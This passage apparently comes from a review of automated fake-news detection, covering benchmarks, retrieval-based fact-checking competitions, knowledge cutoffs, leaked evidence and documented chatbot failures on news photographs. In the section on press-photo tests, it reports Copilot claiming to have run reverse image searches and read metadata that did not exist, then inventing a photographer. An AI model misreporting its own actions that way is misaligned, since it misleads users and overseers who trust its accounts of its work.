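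A similarity score cannot detect a misleading preview whose picture and headline match. Li and colleagues instead had two language models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-4.1, each describe what a reader would conclude from the preview alone and what the same reader would conclude from the whole article. A preview counted as misleading if the two conclusions differed substantially.

The final benchmark has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. Three people checked the 1,000 in the test set and agreed with more than 94% of the labels. Li and colleagues then gave several vision-language models the preview and the full article:

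| Model | Misleading previews caught | Other previews accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 71% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after special training | 88% | 84% |

The smaller Qwen model missed more than half of the misleading previews, even though it was given the article containing the information they left out. Reasoning mainly made it more likely to flag any preview, so it caught more of the misleading ones but also flagged a third of the others. The larger model improved on both measures.

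After training on the two readings and the reasons for each label, the small model matched the large model's overall accuracy of 86%. It reached 84% when trained on the labels alone, so most of the improvement came from training on this kind of example.

These scores are probably higher than they would be on ordinary news. Li and colleagues dropped every preview on which the two labelling models disagreed, which removed many of the doubtful cases. They also built the dataset so that half of the previews are misleading. If only 5% were misleading, then in every 100 previews the large Qwen model would correctly flag about 4 misleading ones and wrongly flag about 4 harmless ones.

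The main benchmark also excludes previews that a new headline could not fix, usually because the picture itself creates the false impression. Image understanding would matter most for detecting these previews.

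## Experiments that supply or withhold outside evidence

The flood post does not give the date of its photograph, so a detector must either have learned it in training or look it up. To measure how much search helps, researchers have run the same models with and without a search engine. They have also compared results on claims from before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Most models do better with search, but it can't help when nobody has published the missing fact. If a test lets the detector read a fact-checker's article about the claim, the detector can copy the article's verdict.

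### Three ways to lack a fact

- **The model never learned it.** A local newspaper printed the flood photograph six years ago, well before the cutoff, but the model's training data did not include that page.
- **The event came after the cutoff.** Storm Ada crossed the town yesterday, so the model cannot know how much rain fell.
- **Nobody has published the evidence yet.** On the morning of the post, there may be no report that the high street stayed dry.

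A model that lacks a fact can guess or decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, measures this with questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. On 1 November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

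Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, 68%, but a net score of only 46. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, the model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. Having more factual knowledge evidently doesn't make a model more likely to decline to answer when it lacks a fact. These were knowledge questions, not news posts, so the rates for a detector could be quite different.

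### The flood post in a fact-checker that retrieves evidence

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition between such fact-checkers. The steps below combine the first paper's baseline program with the third-placed system, which *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026) describes in detail.

1. **Questions.** A language model writes five questions about the claim, using questions that people wrote for similar claims as examples. For the flood post it might ask whether Storm Ada flooded the high street and when the photograph was taken. If it forgets the second question, the later steps may never look for the date.
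2. **Text search.** The program searches the web for the storm and the town, cuts the pages into passages and keeps the 20 that most resemble the claim. Many pages are unreadable because of login walls. For the competition's test claims, the organisers' program extracted text from only 64% of the web addresses it had found this way.
3. **Reverse image search.** Google Lens returns up to 30 pages with similar pictures, perhaps including the old newspaper page. Ullrich and Drchal often got no results at all for older claims or graphic pictures, and they could not read many Facebook and Instagram posts.
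4. **Date filter.** In a test, the program discards pages published after the claim, because nobody could have read them when the post appeared. It has to estimate the publication dates, and a wrong estimate could remove the newspaper page.
5. **Selection.** The program keeps 7 text passages and the first 9 usable results for each picture. If the newspaper page is tenth, the model never receives it.
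6. **Verdict.** The language model GPT-5.1 receives the post and the selected text, writes down its evidence with sources and chooses a verdict. It does not receive the pictures from the retrieved pages, only a note that each page had a similar one. It could therefore mistake a different flood in the same street for the one in the post.

Ullrich and Drchal's own program leaves the questions until the last step and writes them together with the answers.

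To choose 7 passages from the 20, the program has to avoid picking seven copies of the same report. It uses a standard method that adds one passage at a time, always the one with the highest value of

0.8 × (similarity to the claim) − 0.2 × (similarity to the closest passage already chosen).

Suppose the program has already chosen a news agency's report on the storm. A near copy of that report has a similarity of 0.79 to the claim and 0.95 to the chosen report, which gives it a score of 0.44. A table of rainfall figures has similarities of 0.70 and 0.30, which gives it a score of 0.50. The program therefore picks the table, although the copy is more similar to the claim.

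### A competition that counts verdicts only with evidence

The AVerImaTeC test set has 352 claims with pictures, all taken from fact-checking articles. Systems had to label each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. They could use only evidence from before the claim, and the collection the organisers supplied left out fact-checking websites.

Fact-checkers had refuted 78.1% of the test claims, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be right on 275 of the 352. To keep such a program from scoring well, Cao and colleagues counted a correct verdict only if the system had also found at least 30% of the evidence that human annotators had recorded for that claim. The system therefore had to find one piece of evidence if the annotators had recorded three, and two if they had recorded four.

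| Team | Main model | Score | Claims counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.5455 | 192 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini-3-Pro | 0.5369 | 189 |
| AIC CTU (Ullrich and Drchal) | GPT-5.1 | 0.3466 | 122 |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.2557 | 90 |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.2358 | 83 |
| fv | Not described | 0.1591 | 56 |
| Baseline | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.1136 | 40 |

The top two teams were only three claims apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winner failed on 160 claims, but the score doesn't separate wrong verdicts from correct ones with insufficient evidence.

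The evidence scores are also rough. They come from another language model, Gemma 3, which compared each system's evidence with the annotators'. Its scores for how much of the annotators' evidence a system had covered correlated weakly with human ratings (0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters). For the winning team the correlation was 0.06. The human raters gave Ullrich and Drchal's evidence 3.84 out of 5 and the winner's 4.0, although the official scores are far apart.

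How a system words its evidence seems to explain some of this. When Ullrich and Drchal submitted each question with its answer instead of the answer alone, their score on the 152 development claims rose from 0.31 to 0.39.

Cao and colleagues draw three lessons from the competition:

- Better tools for reading web pages pay off. By loading pages in an automated browser, HUMANE gained 24.4% more text about the claims and 15.7% more about the pictures.
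- A system should use several reverse image search engines, because a single one may return nothing.
- The best teams relied on closed commercial models, which still have a clear advantage over open ones.

The competition can't show how much each of these contributed, because the teams' systems differed in many ways at once. Ullrich and Drchal, for example, did not run their system without the reverse image search. ADA-AGGR removed the question-answering step from its system, which saved a lot of computing time and reduced performance only slightly, so it is unclear whether a fact-checker needs to write and answer questions.

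All the systems did badly on the 21 claims for which the annotators had found too little evidence. The winning system got none of them right, and the baseline did best with four. Part of the reason may be the evidence rule, which applied to these claims too. But a fact-checker that rarely labels claims as lacking evidence is still a problem, because new claims are the most likely to lack it.

### Claims from after the cutoff

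The best data on the knowledge cutoff come from VeriTaS, the benchmark by Rothermel and colleagues that scores several properties of a claim separately. It contains 25,000 claims, 1,000 from each quarter between early 2020 and early 2026. Half of the claims are accurate. Fact-checkers rarely review accurate claims, so language models wrote most of the accurate ones by correcting false ones. For the flood post, the corrected claim would be that the photograph shows a winter flood from six years ago.

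Each claim's overall score, from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (acceptable as presented), is the lowest of its scores for context, truth and completeness, so the flood post gets −1 for its false context. The fourth property, whether the picture is authentic, doesn't count, because an accurate post may contain an AI-generated picture.

Rothermel and colleagues measure a detector's error as the average squared difference between its score and the correct one. Confusing −1 with +1 costs 2² = 4, and answering 0, for "not enough information", costs 1. Suppose a model is right with probability *p* whenever it commits to −1 or +1. Its expected error is then

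4(1 − *p*),

which is below 1 only if *p* is above 0.75. A model that is less sure than that does better by answering 0.

The next table shows results for six of the eight models tested on claims from the first quarter of 2026, after every model's cutoff. "Correct" means that the model put the claim in the right group (negative, unsure or positive). With search, a model could run up to five queries per claim and received only pages from before the claim.

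| Model | Error without search | Error with search | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.887 | 0.318 | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 45.3% | 59.6% |

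Search reduced the error for every model except GPT-4o. It cut the error by more than half for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5, and by almost half for GPT-5.2. Without search, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar errors but very different shares of correct answers. GPT-5.2 seems to have hedged much more often, which lowers the error on this measure.

The missing knowledge mainly caused false alarms. Without search, Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 1.10 on accurate claims and 0.17 on false ones. Search lowered the error on accurate claims to 0.37 and left the error on false claims unchanged. Apparently the model tended to reject true reports of events it had no information about.

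A more elaborate fact-checker doesn't necessarily use search better. DEFAME, a specialised system that plans its own searches, had an error of 0.282 when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while the same model with the simple search tool had 0.183.

Rothermel and colleagues compared errors over time using 2,500 claims from the whole period. Without search, the models' average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before their cutoffs to more than 0.8 on later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Later claims include more videos, which are harder to check, but the error also rose for text-only claims.

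The rise may occur because a model's training data contains less about recent events, or because it includes fact-checkers' verdicts on older claims. Either way, a test made up of old claims overstates how well a detector would work on today's news.

Search reduced GPT-5.2's error more on the newest claims than overall. With search, its error fell from 0.520 to 0.325 over the whole period and from 0.701 to 0.353 in the newest quarter.

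AVerImaTeC seems to show the opposite pattern. Cao and colleagues compared claims from before and after January 2025, the cutoff of the winner's model, and most teams did better on the newer ones. The winner scored 53% on the older claims and 73% on the newer ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find online. But only 22 claims are from after the cutoff, and the 95% interval for the winner's 73% is about 52% to 87%, so the difference could be due to chance. These systems also had evidence, whereas the clearest rise in VeriTaS is for models without search.

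### When no page contradicts the claim

A search engine can find only what someone has written. In 2020 a claim circulated that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) point out in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that before the first fact-check, no page would have said that vaccine production was not going to kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to write one. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it rested on a false assumption about squalene, an ingredient that comes from sharks.

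To find out how common this is, Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checks of 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25, mostly because checking them required analyzing pictures or identifying scams, and sorted the rest by the main way fact-checkers had refuted them.

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| They showed that its source or reasoning did not support it | 35 |
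| They found evidence that directly contradicts it | 20 |
| They traced it to an unreliable source, such as a satirical article | 14 |
| They found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| They relied on expert statements | 1 |

Only 20 of the 75 claims (27%) could be refuted with evidence that doesn't depend on knowing where the claim came from. With so few claims, the true share could be between about 18% and 38%. In a small trial, two of the researchers agreed on the category for 9 of 10 claims.

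For 49 claims, the fact-checkers had to know the source each claim was based on. One of these said that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022. The tax legislation behind the claim contains no such plan, but it doesn't mention the claim either. The legislation becomes evidence only once the checker knows that the claim misreads it.

Glockner and colleagues argue that a program that receives only the text of a claim faces a circular problem. It has to connect the claim to its source before it can refute it, but because the two say different things, making that connection requires already knowing that the claim is a distortion. The program can avoid this problem by using context, such as where the claim first appeared and what its author linked to.

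A picture can provide that kind of context. If a reverse image search finds the flood photograph on a six-year-old page, the match shows that the post and the page depict the same flood, even though their texts give different dates. The detector can then reject the post without any report about yesterday's rain. Miscaptioned photographs may therefore be easier to refute than text claims, as long as an older copy is online.

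### Evidence that contains the verdict

Once fact-checkers publish an article about a claim, a detector can find it and copy the verdict. Researchers call such material leaked evidence. Copying the verdict is useful when an old rumour returns, but it doesn't show that the detector could judge a new one.

Leaked evidence is common in fact-checking datasets. *An In-Depth Survey on Multimodal Automatic Fact-Checking Datasets* (Gallegos Carvajal, Portelli and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 datasets with text and pictures or video, 13 of which supply evidence. In 62% of cases, the evidence came directly from fact-checking websites. Glockner and colleagues had earlier examined ten text datasets of real-world false claims. The evidence was leaked in five of them and insufficient to refute the claims in the other five. Models they trained on MultiFC, one of the leaky datasets, relied on the leaked evidence.

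The Factify 2 competition shows how a leak can raise scores. *Findings of Factify 2* (Suryavardan, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes 50,000 pairs of a claim and a document, both with text and a picture. Programs had to decide whether the document supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. Eight of the nine teams scored at least 98.5% on refuted claims, and four of them scored 100%. Their scores for the other four categories ranged from 71% to 91%.

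The documents for refuted claims came from fact-checking websites, and most of the others came from news outlets. Suryavardan and colleagues suggest that the classifiers recognised the difference in writing style between fact-checkers and news reporters, so they could pick out refuted claims without comparing them with the documents. The classifiers could also have used the claims alone, because the supported ones came mostly from the Twitter accounts of four news organisations. Running the classifiers once with only the document and once with only the claim would have shown which of the two they relied on.

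AVerImaTeC and VeriTaS filter evidence by date to prevent leaks, and AVerImaTeC also removes fact-checking sites from the evidence it supplies. These filters can't remove fact-checks from a model's training data. The AVerImaTeC test set includes 330 claims from before January 2025, so Gemini-2.5-Pro's training data may already have contained some of the verdicts.

### Joining image checks with retrieval

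An image detector can't identify a false caption on an unedited photograph, and a search for the caption's claim may miss an altered face. *D-SECURE* (Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh, 2026) combines the two methods. The system first runs DEFAME, the search method, which here uses a small open model. If DEFAME refutes the post, that verdict is final. If not, HAMMER, which detects altered text and pictures, checks the post and can still reject it. In a second version, a language model produces the verdict from both results.

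| Test set | HAMMER | DEFAME | Combined by rules | Combined by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM4 (edited news posts) | 90.7% | 64.1% | 93.6% | 82.4% |
| DGM4+ (generated scenes) | 18.1% | 78.2% | 82.0% | 86.0% |
| VERITE | 41.8% | 62.7% | 61.6% | 69.4% |
| Fakeddit | 58.1% | 79.2% | 74.7% | 78.1% |

The combination did better than either part on three of the four sets, but the scores are hard to interpret. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted "not enough information" as correct for every post, so a program that always gave this answer would have scored 100%. This favored DEFAME, which gave the answer often, over HAMMER, which could not give it. On DGM4, eight of the nine equally large categories are manipulated, so always answering "manipulated" would have scored 88.9%, close to HAMMER's result.

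A fifth set, with 300 fact-checked claims, is more informative because the system had to give the exact label. DEFAME scored 38.6% on it, HAMMER 44.5% and the best combination 47.7%. Always answering "refuted" would have scored at least 43%, so combining the two programs helped little on real claims.

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a cleaner comparison, testing the same models with and without tools. Each model received a picture without a caption and had to decide whether the situation it showed was real, regardless of whether AI had made the picture. With tools, the model could search the web, run a reverse image search, read pages and look at the picture again, but it could not open fact-checking sites. The test set has 377 pictures of real situations and 1,150 of false ones.

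| Model | Balanced accuracy, picture only | Balanced accuracy, with tools | Correct with sufficient reasons, picture only | Correct with sufficient reasons, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.7% | 71.7% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7% | 72.3% | 1.7% | 42.9% |

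The tools changed the models' reasons far more than their verdicts. Without the tools, the models were often right but rarely named the fact that settled the question. Their low score for naming it is unsurprising, because they had no way to look it up. Another caveat is that Gemini 3.7 Flash judged the reasons, including its own.

Retrieval also made the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, more likely to label a picture false. With tools, it caught 93% of the false pictures instead of 52%, but its false alarm rate rose from 21% to 49%. It may have treated a failure to find evidence as a sign that the picture was false. The web search in the detector by Shopnil and colleagues appears to have had a similar effect.

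Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of successful investigations. Its false alarm rate fell to 20%, and its balanced accuracy rose to 79.1%. Balanced accuracy dropped to 74.4% without web search and to 74.5% without image search. The share of correct verdicts with sufficient reasons fell more steeply, from 52% to 36% without web search and to 40% without image search.

### A tenth of the errors or most of the claims

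Missing background knowledge explains only 10% of the 100 errors that He and colleagues reviewed. But Cao and colleagues report that fact-checkers used written evidence for 84.7% of the AVerImaTeC test claims and reverse image search for 67.3%, so at least 52% of the claims must have involved both. It seems odd that a detector without outside evidence so rarely fails for lack of it if checking a claim nearly always requires such evidence.

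One figure is a share of errors and the other a share of claims, but the formula for error rates puts them on the same scale. Suppose 84.7% of the posts in He and colleagues' test set also required outside evidence. With an overall error rate of 6.2%, the detector's error rate on those posts would be

6.2% × 10 ÷ 84.7 = 0.7%.

The detector would then have judged more than 99% of these posts correctly without the evidence they required, which is hard to believe. There are several better explanations:

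- **The posts differ.** Fact-checkers pick claims that are worth investigating, while He and colleagues' dataset may contain many fakes that are obvious from the text or the picture.
- **The detector used shortcuts.** A fact-checker needs evidence to refute a story, but a classifier can get the label right by recognising the publisher's style.
- **The review put knowledge errors elsewhere.** Each mistake got only one cause. A satirical story that the detector believed would count as subtle wording, even if one fact about the world would have exposed it.
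- **Fact-checkers have to show their work.** They cite written evidence even for claims that a well-informed reader would reject at once, so 84.7% is probably higher than the share of claims that nobody could judge without it.

The experiments with search are better evidence than either figure, because they change only what the model can look up. On the newest VeriTaS claims, search cut Gemini 3 Flash's incorrect answers by about half, from 18.6% to 9.5%, but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only about a tenth, from 18.9% to 17.1%. How much missing knowledge matters therefore depends on the model as well as the claims. Part of the difference could come from how well each model searches, since a model that retrieves the wrong page still lacks the fact it needs.

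## Failures of systems in public use

In the experiments with search, researchers chose the claims and already knew the correct verdicts. In public use, people ask chatbots about pictures that nobody has checked yet, search engines place AI-written summaries above their links, and platforms remove posts automatically. Few of these systems were built to detect fake news, but people treat their answers as verdicts. Journalists and fact-checkers have documented failures of all four types.

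### Satire as a source

Ben Black runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran. On April Fools' Day 2020 he published a story that Guinness World Records had recognised the town for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. According to the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, he searched for the story five years later and found that Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, presented the record as real. Google said it was looking into it.

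Black had marked the story as a joke on the afternoon he published it, but a national news website copied it, and a website for learner drivers later repeated it. If the summary relied on one of these copies, a program that recognises satirical publishers would not have helped, because nothing about a driving website suggests satire.

A list of satirical publishers could have prevented some earlier mistakes in Google's AI summaries. Soon after Google introduced them in 2024, one included the advice to eat "at least one small rock a day". The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* traced this to a 2021 Onion headline. Fortune (2024) describes a similar answer about the minerals in rocks. Another summary used a story from The Needling, a satirical site in Seattle, about when Mount Rainier would erupt. GeekWire reports that the summary stayed up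 for a few days before it was corrected.

Chatbots also mistake satire for factual reporting. When journalists asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it named a satirical segment on Radio France as its source and linked to a video from The Telegraph, according to Press Gazette.

### News photographs moved to another country

On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP photographed Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When users on X asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, where the picture came from, it answered that the picture showed a seven-year-old in Yemen in October 2018.

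Because of this false alarm, people accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation. AFP could easily establish the truth because the photograph was its own. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that Grok eventually corrected itself but repeated the Yemen claim the next day. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the picture in Yemen, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

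The mistake is a case of missing background knowledge. The picture was too new to be in either model's training data, and both may have relied on older, better-known pictures of famine.

Something similar may have happened with another photograph from Gaza, of a girl at a food distribution point. Grok identified her as a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in 2014, according to *The Gaza hunger crisis* by the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. RTVE, the EBU's Spanish member, confirmed that the photograph came from Gaza. AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* found that a different picture, taken by a Reuters photographer in 2014, did show a Yazidi girl with similar features.

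Grok also misjudged video of the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025. One clip, which numerous news organisations had verified, showed a bystander confronting an attacker. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that Grok described it as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree and suggested that it might be staged. Grok said another scene from the attack showed a cyclone, and corrected this only after a user asked it to look again. Information Age asked xAI, Grok's developer, how the errors had happened and received the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

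### When the search returns the false caption

Systems also make the opposite mistake and accept false captions. In 2025, fact-checkers at Full Fact used Google Lens to search for stills from misleading videos they had already investigated. For at least ten of the clips, the AI summary above the results was wrong or did not mention that the footage was not real. The table gives six examples from Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025).

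| Clip | Google's summary | What it really was | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on a beach | Dover Beach in England | Apparently Goa, India | Text-image contradiction |
| An airliner taking off | The Air India plane that crashed in June 2025 | A take-off from Heathrow in May 2024 | Text-image contradiction |
| A burning mosque | Barcelona | Indonesia | Text-image contradiction |
| A crowd with Palestinian flags | Pope Francis's funeral in April 2025 | A gathering in December 2023 | Text-image contradiction |
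| Wrecked warplanes | Possibly Russian aircraft | Almost certainly AI-generated | Doctored image |
| Military aircraft | An Israeli jet releasing flares | The video game Arma 3 | Doctored image |

Like the flood post, the first four could also count as missing knowledge.

Google reproduced some of the errors and blamed the search results. It said the search had found web pages and social media posts that showed the right picture with false information, which the summary then used. A search for the flood photograph could fail in the same way if most of the results were new copies with the August caption.

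In March 2026 Grok accepted an X user's false caption that described a video of a fire in Glasgow as firefighting in Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) matched the clip to footage that the BBC had also used. Grok also labelled a genuine photograph of the same fire as AI-generated.

### Generated pictures accepted, real ones doubted

A company's chatbot may not recognise pictures from its own image generator. AFP (2025) found that a picture of a protest was made with Google's Gemini, but Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both identified it as genuine.

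Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested three chatbots on videos from OpenAI's generator Sora. Sora puts a visible watermark on its videos, but people can easily remove it. Without the watermark, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, OpenAI's own ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%.

A watermark can also lead to a real photograph being labelled as fake. In late 2026 a photograph of the American congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father carried an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explains that the scene was real, but someone had digitally altered parts of the picture to protect the family's privacy. A version without the AI edit later became available. A platform that labels every picture with such a watermark as "AI-generated"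 would mislabel this one, although the watermark correctly recorded that a tool had altered the file.

Publishing a fact-check does not always correct chatbots' answers. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims and misleading pictures before and after writing about them. Afterwards, two versions of Gemini still accepted a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. A newer version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, although only the caption was wrong.

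### Why these cases do not give an error rate

A confirmed case proves that a system can fail in a certain way. To know how often it does, we would also need to know how many similar questions it answered correctly, and almost nobody records that. If people asked a chatbot about a million pictures a day and it was wrong about one in a thousand, it would give 1,000 wrong answers a day, more than enough for regular news reports of its failures.

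The known cases are also unusual. Black noticed the error about Cwmbran because he had invented the story, and AFP knew where its own photographer had been. If a chatbot gave the wrong year for an unremarkable street scene, probably nobody would notice. Grok may be prominent in these reports partly because its replies on X are public, while most conversations with ChatGPT or Gemini are private.

Fact-checkers who test chatbots themselves avoid some of this bias, but they usually start from material that has already fooled people. Full Fact's 2026 investigation lists dozens of errors without giving the number of questions asked, so readers can't tell which chatbot was wrong most often. Repeating a question may also produce a different answer, as when Google Lens gave Full Fact different summaries for the same picture.

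### Ten press photographs and 280 queries

Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers showed seven chatbots ten genuine, widely published news photographs and asked whether each was real and where, when and from whom it came. They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right location, date and photographer.

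Of the 280 answers, 14 (5%) met that standard. GPT-5, the newest model, succeeded just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot answered 40 queries, GPT-5 must have given at least 11 of the correct answers, leaving at most 3 for the other six combined.

The standard is strict because it includes the photographer's name, which a reader doesn't need to know whether a photograph shows Gaza or Yemen. The chatbots did best on locations, followed by dates and then photographers. But the researchers point out that a fact-checker could find all three fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

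A reverse image search compares the colours, shapes and patterns in a photograph with those of stored pictures. The chatbots mostly described the photograph in words instead and searched for those words, which can fit many pictures. One model placed a photograph of a kitchen with a collapsed ceiling after the 2023 earthquake in Morocco in Ukraine, where shelling had left a kitchen that fits the same description.

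Perplexity and Grok reached different conclusions about a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia. Perplexity used a Spanish number plate, the architecture and the muddy water to identify the flood and eventually the photographer. Grok noticed many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt with the words "Venice Beach" and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

All ten photographs were genuine, so the test measures false alarms but not missed fakes. Every chatbot called at least one photograph AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high model did so for six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph from Gaza because it had not found the picture in any reputable outlet. Qwen3.5-9B also seems to have treated a failed search as evidence of a fake in the tests with and without tools.

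The chatbots sometimes invented their explanations. Copilot claimed to have run several reverse image searches on a picture from the Myanmar earthquake and to have read its metadata, although the file contained none. It concluded that a John Smith had taken the picture in Moscow.

The 5% figure is based on only ten photographs, so it is rough, and companies have since released newer models. Full Fact's 2026 list shows that the same kinds of error still occur, but not whether they have become rarer.

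### Questions about false claims

Larger tests have used written questions. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims in the news and found that they repeated the claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period, according to The Decoder. NewsGuard linked both changes to web search, which the companies had added during that year.

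Part of the increase comes from the chatbots answering more questions. In 2024 they answered 69% of them, so 18 false answers per 100 questions were about 26% of the answers given. Among answered questions, the false share therefore rose from about 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the headline figures suggest. The share of questions with a correct rebuttal also grew, from about 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's warning that chatbots had become more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news, when reliable pages are scarcest.

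Results were better in a newer test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions, and about three quarters of the 180 answers rebutted the story.

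An answer counted as a rebuttal only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it correctly and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed this test on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. It attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that no official confirmation could be found.

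NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above the search results failed more often. Bing's summaries did worst, failing to rebut the stories most of the time. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating summaries for them, which fixes those queries but not necessarily similar ones. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context.

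All 15 stories were false, so the test measures only misses, and a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered ordinary news questions in 14 languages. They found problems with accuracy in 20% of the answers, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. In one, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope months after his death, an example of outdated knowledge. The 20% covers any inaccuracy in an answer about the news, so it doesn't measure how often the assistants misjudge fake posts.

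### Satire removed by Meta

Platforms judge far more posts than any of these tests include, but they publish little about what kinds of mistakes they make. Some of the best information comes from the Oversight Board, which is funded by Meta but reviews the company's moderation decisions independently.

The Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) concerns an Instagram post with an invented thread in which Musk reacts to offensive content. Meta removed the post, a user appealed, and Meta reversed its decision after the Board raised the case. The Board describes the same sequence for a cartoon about the oppression of Afghan women under the Taliban. In both cases Meta was judging whether the post supported dangerous organisations or individuals, not whether it was true, but the mistake resembles a detector's false alarm on satire.

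Wrongful removals can result from human error as well as software failure. In 2024 Meta took down a satirical picture of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidates for president and vice-president. The company blamed human error, according to Reuters' *Facebook should keep up satirical Harris-Walz nipple-pinching post, oversight board says* (2024). Meta's Oversight Board saw the removal as a sign that the company enforces its rules too strictly against satire and political speech.

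Software clearly contributed to the wrongful removal of a cartoon in a case from Colombia. In September 2020 a Facebook user posted the cartoon, which resembled the crest of the national police but showed three officers beating someone. Meta had wrongly added it to a Media Matching Service bank, a collection of forbidden pictures that its software uses to find and remove copies. Users appealed against 215 of the removals, and 210 of the appeals succeeded, the Oversight Board reports.

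Of the 215 appeals, 98% succeeded, but all of them concerned the same cartoon, so they reflect one bad decision that the software repeated. People are also more likely to appeal when they think a removal was unjustified. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often Meta's removals, or even its removals of satire, are wrong. Such an error can persist even when appeals succeed. More than 200 successful appeals did not get the cartoon out of the bank, and Meta restored the remaining copies only after the Board took up the case.

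The Oversight Board told Meta to remove harmless pictures from the banks more quickly. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta said it was testing a tool that uses appeals to find patterns in false alarms. The tool could find mistakes that many users contest, but it would miss posts whose authors never appeal.
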